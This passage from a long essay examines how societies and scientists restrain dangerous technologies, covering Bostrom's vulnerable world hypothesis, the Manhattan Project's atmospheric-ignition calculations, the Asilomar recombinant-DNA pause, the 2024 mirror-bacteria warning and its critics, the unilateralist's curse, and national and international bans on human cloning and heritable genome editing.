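Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to that last group, which would be over 8,000 people today. With easy nukes, only a few hundred of them would need to succeed. Other black balls would cause catastrophe through ordinary self-interest. If a technology made a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, two frightened governments might each rush to strike first, even if neither wanted war.

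Bostrom opposes stopping all invention because he thinks a complete stop is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe through permanent stagnation. He does favour avoiding particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. This kind of restraint requires some idea of how dangerous a technology would be before anyone invents it. It can give people time to build defences, but it offers no lasting protection if destruction remains easier than defence.

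The general remedies Bostrom describes are much more drastic. To stop individuals, a state might make everyone wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they came in and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Stopping states would require an authority able to force every country to comply, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone.

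Governments might prefer to wait for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that changes how people see the danger. Bostrom replies that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the disaster. He suggests states could in theory build the system in advance and leave it mostly off, though he accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

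The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical that small groups are becoming more able to damage the world, and says he has seen no data showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. His first point is weaker than it looks, because a single black ball could arrive without a prior trend. But without a trend or some other evidence, it is hard to say how likely a black ball is, and Bostrom accepts that the case for his remedies is roughly proportional to that likelihood. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

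The remedies also have terrible worst cases. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow reform. His definition of technology includes institutions and methods of organisation, so worldwide surveillance could itself be a black ball. Maximin is little help here, because building the system and refusing to build it could both end in permanent disaster.

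### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, had to decide whether a possible catastrophe was a reason not to build it. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might cause nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for it to fuse too, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men decided they needed more experiments to rule it out.

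Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, looked at the problem and concluded that a runaway reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then made more detailed calculations. In 1946, the year after the first test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report.

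The physicists reasoned that a fire in the air could spread only if it produced energy faster than it lost it. They assumed that each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that could go into the motion of the resulting particles. Nobody had measured how often such nuclei fuse, so they made a generous estimate from the size of the nuclei. The fire loses energy because the hot nuclei pass it to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays that escape through the air, which is transparent to them. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and a fire goes out if this ratio is above 1.

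The safety factor fell as the temperature rose but stayed above 1. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's lowest figure, about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV. But 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946), in a public explanation, put the air or water around a bomb at roughly 1 million degrees, where fusion is far rarer.

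Bethe also considered how the theory might be wrong. Nuclei sometimes react unusually often at particular energies, an effect called resonance, but he found that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak. Stars provided another check, since they contain the same elements as air and water and, at about 20 million degrees, take millions or billions of years to burn them. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside stars also came from theory.

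### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article that the novelist Pearl Buck based on a conversation with Compton, and probably not from the calculations themselves. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's summary of Buck's article gives the threshold as one in three million, which is nine times as strict.

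Bethe denied that such a probability had ever existed. He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also raises doubts about the interview, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The threshold is therefore poor evidence of how anyone made the decision.

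The number is still useful to think about. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. That might look acceptable if it ended sooner a war that had killed tens of millions. It looks much less acceptable if the loss includes every future generation. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. That position is close to maximin and hard to reconcile with accepting any threshold above zero.

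A calculated probability also leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that it contained a serious mistake and, if it did, one chance in 100 that the air would ignite. That alone would make the risk ten in a million, which is above Compton's supposed limit. Bostrom points out that American scientists made such a mistake before the 15-megaton hydrogen bomb test of March 1954. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

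An error that large, a factor of 2.5, would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. But the physicists of 1945 didn't need an accurate prediction for 100 billion degrees, because the bomb was so far below the danger point that even large errors would not have mattered. They had identified the mechanism that might destroy the world and could put an upper limit on it using physics already tested in laboratories. This made going ahead defensible as far as ignition was concerned. Critics of superintelligence say its developers can't meet the same standard.

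The good outcome alone would not have justified the decision, since even a bomb with a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere would probably have left it intact. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had found such a chance and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. He suspects the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, told him of a similar danger, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted". But Germany gave up on the bomb mainly for practical reasons, so its decision doesn't count as restraint.

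The American check had weaknesses too. The 1946 report called for more work because its argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and Bethe insisted on a new analysis before any test of an improved bomb. Physicists at Oak Ridge did not begin measuring nitrogen fusion directly until the 1950s, using a machine built for the purpose. They found the reaction less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know.

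## How scientists halt their own research

Physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a bomb could ignite the air while the rest of the project carried on. In 1974, molecular biologists paused some of their experiments until they better understood a danger they couldn't put an upper limit on. Fifty years later, another group of biologists gave up a research goal that was still at least a decade away.

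### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg put off that step. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published an easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do experiments like the one Berg had put off.

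In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA, and asked for no limits on the rest of molecular biology. They had no way to enforce these requests, but laboratories generally complied. This was restraint by the definition used here, because the signatories could do the experiments, stood to gain priority and prestige from them, and held back for fear of harm.

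The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Watson now wanted to end the pause, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that any guidelines would harden into law. The lawyers warned that researchers could be sued if their work infected someone. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and nearly everyone approved it the next day.

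The statement let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The safest experiments needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the most dangerous needed airlocks, showers and rooms kept at low pressure so that air flowed inwards. The scientists also agreed to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They still put off a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

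The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into formal guidelines in 1976. Institutions that took NIH grants had to follow them, and companies did so voluntarily. As researchers gained experience without accidents, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Researchers first used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

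Critics see Asilomar as a false alarm. In *Mirror Life* (2025), the blogger Stephen Turner endorses the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus's argument that scientists have repeatedly called for bans over imagined disasters that never happened. The decades of safe work after the rules were relaxed suggest that the early fears were excessive. But nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out delayed the field by a few months and caused some inconvenience.

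### The Soviet exception

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. By then the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty the country had signed in 1972. Its scientists used the new genetic techniques to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to several antibiotics, work close to the first type of experiment that Berg's group had asked scientists not to do.

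The Soviet case suggests that a scientists' pause mainly reaches researchers who publish, apply for grants and care what their colleagues think. Their reasons to comply mean much less to people working in secret for a state that wants the weapon. Berg's group was trying to prevent accidents in open laboratories, and the Soviet case doesn't show that the pause failed to do that.

### Mirror bacteria

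Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make some molecules of the opposite handedness. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. A cell that reversed a few of its molecules at a time would stop working, so a mirror bacterium could not evolve from existing life and would exist only if someone built it.

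In isolation, a mirror bacterium should behave just like the ordinary one it was copied from. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that the danger comes from the bacterium's contact with other life. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells normally cut a bacterium's proteins into short pieces and display them, which helps the body produce antibodies. In experiments, individual mirror proteins resisted this cutting and didn't reliably trigger antibodies.

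Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the animal. They wouldn't need to be adapted to a particular host, so they might infect a very wide range of animals and plants.

In soil and water, viruses called phages limit the number of ordinary bacteria. A phage has to attach to a bacterium and use the bacterium's machinery to copy itself, and neither step would work with a mirror cell. Amoebae and other predators might struggle to digest mirror cells. Most antibiotics also have a handedness, so they would probably have little effect.

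Mirror bacteria would have one serious handicap, because much of their potential food would have the wrong handedness. They couldn't use natural glucose at first, for example. But *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are common enough in nature and inside animals to support growth. Engineers could also give mirror bacteria a way to use natural glucose.

Much of the warning about mirror organisms is extrapolation, because nobody can fully test it without making one. McCarty and Moorhouse point out in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report behind the warning. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the shorter article in *Science* exaggerated the danger. The immunologists' association AAI (2025) reports that he wanted more discussion of how the immune system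 might respond and of the many drugs that might help. Researchers can settle part of this dispute safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

### Giving up the goal

In December 2024, 38 authors published the warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Some had spent years working towards mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for a project to design and build them, and according to McCarty and Moorhouse, the authors included recipients of the grant.

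Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of the scientists who changed course. She told Zimmer (2024), in the New York Times, that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life". In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, she recalls working on one part of the problem, making long mirror molecules, without the training to judge what a finished cell might do to ecosystems or human health. She also happened to do biosafety work, which brought her into early discussions of the danger. She was persuaded when her colleagues could not think of a reliable way to make mirror life safe.

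This group doubted the safeguard that had reassured people at Asilomar. A mirror bacterium could be made dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without it, and someone with moderate training could deliberately remove the dependence. A leak of weakened *E. coli* in 1976 would probably have been a local problem, whereas a leak of mirror bacteria might be permanent, because nobody could spread antibiotics or engineered phages through every ecosystem on Earth.

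The researchers also gave up little. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. This case therefore meets Gardiner's condition that the people deciding care little about further gains.

Two authors writing for Think Global Health said that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In July 2026, Ireland still knew of no group trying to make mirror life (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026).

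### Ting Zhu's dissent

Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger people or the environment. But he objects to restricting basic research so early in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025). His laboratory makes mirror molecules, and he declared competing interests.

Zhu mainly argues that a mirror cell is very far off. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins, and it is still years from success. A living mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. In 2025 nobody could assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living ones.

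Zhu therefore proposes waiting for that achievement and using it as a checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to pass rules and would know more by then. Researchers might also have developed enzymes that could detect and destroy mirror organisms.

This is a reasonable way to avoid regulating something that may never exist, but the checkpoint may be hard to recognise. In 2026 University of Minnesota researchers reported SpudCell, assembled from non-living components. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes it as able to copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though it isn't alive in the usual sense. It is debatable whether SpudCell meets Zhu's test. A research group at RAND, an American policy institute, also raises an objection to waiting. It expects few reliable warning signs before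 the first mirror organism and thinks controls might be useless afterwards.

Zhu compares an early ban to banning molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. The history of recombinant DNA only partly supports this comparison. A complete and lasting ban would have greatly harmed patients, but biologists paused the riskiest cloning experiments and cloning still produced insulin a few years later.

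### Which molecules stay allowed

Zhu and his critics disagree mostly about the components of mirror cells. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for research or medicine. They would forbid making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and would consider monitoring who buys the chemical units of mirror DNA and RNA. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed (mirror-image) amino acid, including etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of them.

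Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up drug discovery by producing mirror proteins in quantity. Speakers at a June 2026 debate, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), called it a crucial missing step towards mirror life. Both are right, so any rule on mirror ribosomes will either lose some medical benefit or let research move closer to creating a dangerous organism.

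One RAND scientist, writing alongside Adamala in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that would-be mass murderers can't do the expensive groundwork themselves, so legitimate scientists should avoid doing it for them. He wants a gap, or "firebreak", too wide for such people ever to cross, even if that means giving up some useful research. Gérard Escher, an adviser at GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, prefers a few narrow red lines. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

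Money doesn't fully explain these positions. Klussmann and Zhu have professional stakes in mirror molecules, but many of those who raised the alarm gave up their own. GESDA notes that funders and networks concerned with existential risk have supported much of the recent work on the danger. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and one of the 38 authors, took his concerns to biosecurity staff at one such funder, Open Philanthropy.

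### What is binding by late 2026

No binding global ban exists. The strongest rule is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), released in July, which bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes biological agents more harmful. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, highlights a footnote that includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Researchers who break the policy can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

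Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy doesn't cover privately funded work. It controls federal funding, and so far officials have promised only to explore rules for private work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November.

The international measures on mirror life are all advice or declarations. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The board called for a global forum to agree on red lines, but it can't oblige any government to join one. A UNESCO bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium, but its call isn't binding either.

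The most detailed plan so far is RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published in July 2026. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, the plan calls for the United States to work with China first, because a pact among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also calls for the country to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. Unlike most weapons, mirror bacteria would not protect a country against a rival that also had them.

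In November RAND followed this with an introductory guide for officials, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the science so that later negotiations can start from agreed facts. Matthew Nicotra also signed the 2024 warning, so the guide isn't a fully independent check on it. A separate RAND project, *Mirror life research trajectories*, starts from the observation that there is no established way to decide which mirror research to restrict and which only to monitor.

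### The unilateralist's curse

A voluntary halt has a weakness even if everyone means well. Suppose 20 teams could each create a dangerous organism, and each independently judges whether it is safe. Each team has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

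When any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the whole group, and that member is more likely than the others to have underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

The chance that at least one team is wrong rises with the number of teams, from about 23% with five to over 99% with 100. To keep the total risk at 5% with 20 teams, each team could be wrong only about once in 390 decisions. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) reports an estimate that creating mirror microbes would cost about half a billion dollars, which keeps the number of capable teams very small for now. Cheaper methods would increase that number, which is the best argument for the RAND scientist's firebreak.

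Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that teams defer to the group rather than act on their own judgment. If the 20 teams went ahead only when at least 11 agreed, the chance of a wrong decision would fall below one in a billion. That figure is far too optimistic, because real teams read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If their errors matched perfectly, the risk would be 5% with or without a vote. A team could also ignore the vote and go ahead anyway.

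### Why these halts worked

Both fields were small when their scientists stopped the work. In 1974 a committee of 11 could include several of the leading researchers in gene splicing, and the people trying to build mirror cells could help write the warning. Scientists who know each other can share evidence before anyone acts and notice when someone goes ahead anyway.

They also acted early, before many people's incomes depended on the work. Boyer co-founded Genentech, which went on to make insulin using bacteria, in 1976, the year after Asilomar. Berg's group might have found it harder to win agreement once investors were waiting for results. Mirror bacteria have no customers. AI researchers have made similar appeals in a field with far more money at stake.

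Berg's letter named particular experiments, and the 2024 warning names a particular organism. This made it fairly easy to tell whether someone was complying, and it left most scientists free to continue their careers. The argument over the mirror ribosome is harder to settle because a ban would prevent some scientists from doing useful work.

These conditions make a halt easier, but they aren't enough to cause one. In 1992 two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, warned in *Science* that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. The field was tiny, the goal was decades away and hardly any money was involved. Yet the warning had little effect for about thirty years, during which American, Chinese and European public funders supported work towards mirror life. Adamala thinks scientists were lucky to catch the problem in time, and wants every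 project to have someone from outside the specialty looking for dangers that its own researchers aren't trained to see.

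## The moral prohibition of human cloning and heritable genome editing

Unlike mirror bacteria, human cloning and embryo editing have would-be customers, including parents who have lost a child and couples who carry a serious inherited disease. Many governments still forbid both, partly because the procedures are dangerous and partly because many people think they would be wrong even if they were safe.

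### What is technically possible

Reproductive cloning means making a baby with the same genes as another person. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, fuses the egg with a cell from the original person, starts it dividing with an electric shock, and places the embryo in a womb. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. Therapeutic cloning begins the same way, but researchers take stem cells from the embryo and never start a pregnancy.

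The legal scholar Henry Greely (2020) writes in *Human reproductive cloning* that a team in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013 and a Chinese group announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. The monkeys were the only live births from about 80 embryos. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human baby.

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. Somatic editing changes other cells in a patient's body, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. American regulators approved the first somatic treatment based on CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, in 2023.

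The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can destroy whole chromosomes. A newer method, base editing, changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported using it on early human embryos without detecting chromosome damage (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*). They still called clinical use premature.

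### Danger and consent

The simplest objection is that the child might suffer. Most cloned animal embryos die, and some survivors have serious defects. Some advocates of cloning said humans might escape these problems, but the National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) answered that human placentas and early development resemble those of other animals closely enough to expect similar defects. Editing can change the wrong part of the genome, or only some of an embryo's cells, and descendants might inherit the mistake.

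It is surprisingly hard to explain how the danger of cloning wrongs the child. A cloned child would not otherwise have existed, so if her life is worth living, she can't say she would have been better off without the procedure. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "non-identity problem". It matters less for editing, because the embryo already exists and a bad edit might injure a child who would have been less ill without it. Few people conclude from this that dangerous cloning is acceptable, and the miscarriages would also harm the women involved.

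The safety objection would no longer apply if the procedure became safe, but proving that is difficult. Tests on animals and embryos can't reveal every risk, so the first children would be experimental subjects, and effects on their own children would take decades to appear. Greely warns in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* that people have died in first human trials of treatments that had previously shown no sign of danger.

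Another objection is that neither the child nor any later descendant can consent. But nobody consents to being conceived, and parents routinely agree to surgery for babies. Lack of consent is therefore mainly a reason to demand a large benefit and a low risk. If an edit safely prevented Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, almost any child would be glad to have had it. Nobody can be as confident that a child would want to be taller or more musical, so the objection to enhancements would remain even if editing were safe.

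### Dignity and an open future

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, published in 1997 a few months after news of Dolly broke, the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that people's disgust at cloning can express a wisdom they can't fully put into words. Disgust alone is a poor guide, since many people once felt it about interracial marriage. In the early 1970s Kass had also opposed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which now accounts for 2.6% of American births.

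Kass also argued that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture, with the child made to someone's design, and that people would always compare a clone with the person who was cloned. The second worry resembles the philosopher Joel Feinberg's "right to an open future", which says that parents should not close off a child's major choices before the child can make them. A clone's genes wouldn't limit those choices much, because identical twins also share their genes and lead different lives. The parents' expectations might, but ambitious parents already put pressure on ordinary children. The worry therefore seems a better reason to question why someone wants a clone than to forbid all cloning.

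In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a grown child can dispute her upbringing with her parents and reject it, but can't reject a genome they chose for her in the same way. He thought she might then be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal. Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that genes received by chance are just as hard to reject. The dispute is therefore about whether it matters that another person chose them, which safety tests can't settle. But Habermas accepted editing to prevent grave illness, where parents can presume the child's consent, so his argument supports a ban on enhancement much more than a ban on treatment.

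### Inequality and the case for going ahead

Ellen Wright Clayton, a physician and lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told Hurt that only the wealthy would get gene editing if it cost millions of dollars per patient, as some gene therapies do now. Embryo editing could be much cheaper. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites an estimate of as little as a few thousand dollars by Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive.

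Madsen Pirie of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The implications of designer babies* that a national ban would itself create inequality, because only people who could afford to travel would get the procedure. This is a fair objection to a ban that only some countries adopt, but it doesn't address the worry that, before prices fall, rich families could acquire advantages that their descendants would inherit. Making the procedure safe would not remove that worry, though public funding might.

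Supporters of reproductive freedom, such as the legal scholar John Robertson, argue that decisions about having children are so personal that a government should interfere only if it can show that this would prevent substantial harm. If editing were safe, this would be a strong argument for letting parents use it against disease.

NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who lost most of her large intestine at 13 because of an inherited condition that leads to cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave Ezra and her husband one embryo without the mutation, but the resulting pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. The couple have since invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company developing embryo editing, and donated three embryos with the mutation to it.

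Most couples in a similar position can already have healthy children by screening their embryos. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, about half the embryos won't inherit it. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive mutation, about three-quarters of the embryos won't have the disease. Editing is essential only when every embryo would be affected, for example when both parents have two copies of a recessive mutation. Greely describes the people it would help as "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". But IVF often yields few embryos. TecnoAndroid reports that one Californian couple had three unaffected embryos after three rounds, probably too few for the three or four children they wanted.

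### From objection to law

The strongest international rules come from the Council of Europe, and they bind only the countries that ratify them. Its biomedicine convention prohibits changes to the human genome that are meant to alter the genomes of descendants. A separate protocol, in force since 2001, forbids making a person genetically identical to another. Its preamble describes this as treating human beings as instruments and violating their dignity (Global Health and Human Rights Database, *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, 1998).

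Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and the United Nations tried to write a worldwide treaty against it. Some governments insisted on banning therapeutic cloning too, while others wanted to allow it for medical research. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the debate, as the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration against all human cloning, which passed 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) notes that the declaration was not binding.

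The prohibition therefore depends mostly on national laws. Qatar Tribune's *Say no to human clones* counts more than 70 countries with bans on reproductive cloning, but Greely points out that many others have never passed one. The United States blocks embryo editing indirectly. A clinic would need permission for a trial from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for about a decade Congress has used the agency's annual budget to stop it from considering such requests. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives put the restriction into its next budget bill in June 2026. As a result, supporters of editing can't run the trials that might persuade Congress to lift the restriction.

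Limits on funding and risks to careers also discourage human cloning. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research soon after the news about Dolly. The political communication scholar David Karpf points out that a university team secretly cloning someone would have to deceive its ethics board for years. Everyone involved would risk being fired, and the junior researchers might never work in science again.

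### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born some months later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

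China had guidelines against the experiment but no specific criminal law. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The government later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports. No scientific journal has published his paper on the twins. Since his release he has returned to gene-editing research without government support, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025).

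The authorities acted only after the twins were born, so the case shows that a small team with access to a fertility clinic can break a ban in secret. Punishment may still have deterred others, since no one else is confirmed to have made an edited baby. Greely suggests that the sentence may have discouraged some ambitious scientists, or only made them more careful about where they work. Doubts about whether the technique was ready probably discouraged others.

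### The startups and the call for ten more years

By 2025 several American companies were openly interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Cathy Tie, a co-founder, then started Origin Genomics, which the Ezras support. Tie says the company wants only to prevent disease, and that it would be unethical not to pursue a treatment that proved safe. NPR reports that Tie was once personally involved with He Jiankui but says he has no role in Origin.

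In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says they also wanted to deny grants and academic rewards to scientists who broke it, and to restrict access to the necessary equipment and materials. The call has no legal force. The organisations represent companies and researchers working on somatic treatments, which embryo editing might one day replace and a scandal could damage. Their safety warning is still credible, because the Columbia team also thinks clinical use would be premature.

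Japan went further in July 2026, when it replaced unenforceable guidelines with a criminal law. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* gives the maximum penalty for implanting an edited embryo as ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal. UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026) reports that the penalties start in July 2027. It also quotes the Japanese bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai as saying that new safety data could justify revising the ban.

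Prohibitions justified mainly by safety will be harder to defend as editing improves. Public opinion may already be shifting, since TecnoAndroid mentions a July 2026 European survey in which more people supported embryo editing than opposed it.

### Whether anyone wanted clones

In the late 1990s many people thought nobody could stop human cloning. Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to do it himself, wrote in Wired in 1998 that someone else would if he didn't. The magazine's February 2001 cover predicted a human clone within 12 months. Karpf, who collected these forecasts, thinks they failed because they relied on a myth of the lone scientific genius, and hears the same rhetoric from AI companies. Real breakthroughs need laboratories, colleagues and years of funding, all of which governments can influence.

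Some enthusiasts tried to get around the law. The Raëlians, a religious group that believes aliens have given it instructions, ran a cloning laboratory in West Virginia until the FDA stopped them, then moved to the Bahamas. By 2004 they claimed to have produced 14 cloned babies, but they never allowed independent tests.

The failed forecasts are good evidence against technological determinism only if many people wanted clones, and there are reasons to doubt that many did. A clone of a dead child would be a different child, and most infertile couples have better options. Scientists lost much of their interest in human cloning after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka found a way to make stem cells similar to those from cloned embryos without using eggs or embryos.

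Cloning was also very hard. The Center for Genetics and Society's *First monkeys, and then us* (2018) says the controversy faded partly because nobody could clone non-human primates. At the success rate of the monkey cloning reported in 2018, one human baby would take about 40 cloned embryos and several surrogate mothers. A woman usually produces 10 to 20 eggs in a round of IVF, so 40 embryos would take two to four rounds even if every egg became an embryo.

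Greely doesn't think weak demand fully explains the lack of attempts. There are still grieving parents, egotistical billionaires and scientists who want to be famous, and companies make money cloning pets and polo ponies. He calls it "a real mystery" that nobody even announces plans any more. Demand also depends partly on the prohibition, because people are less likely to want something disreputable and dangerous that no clinic offers.

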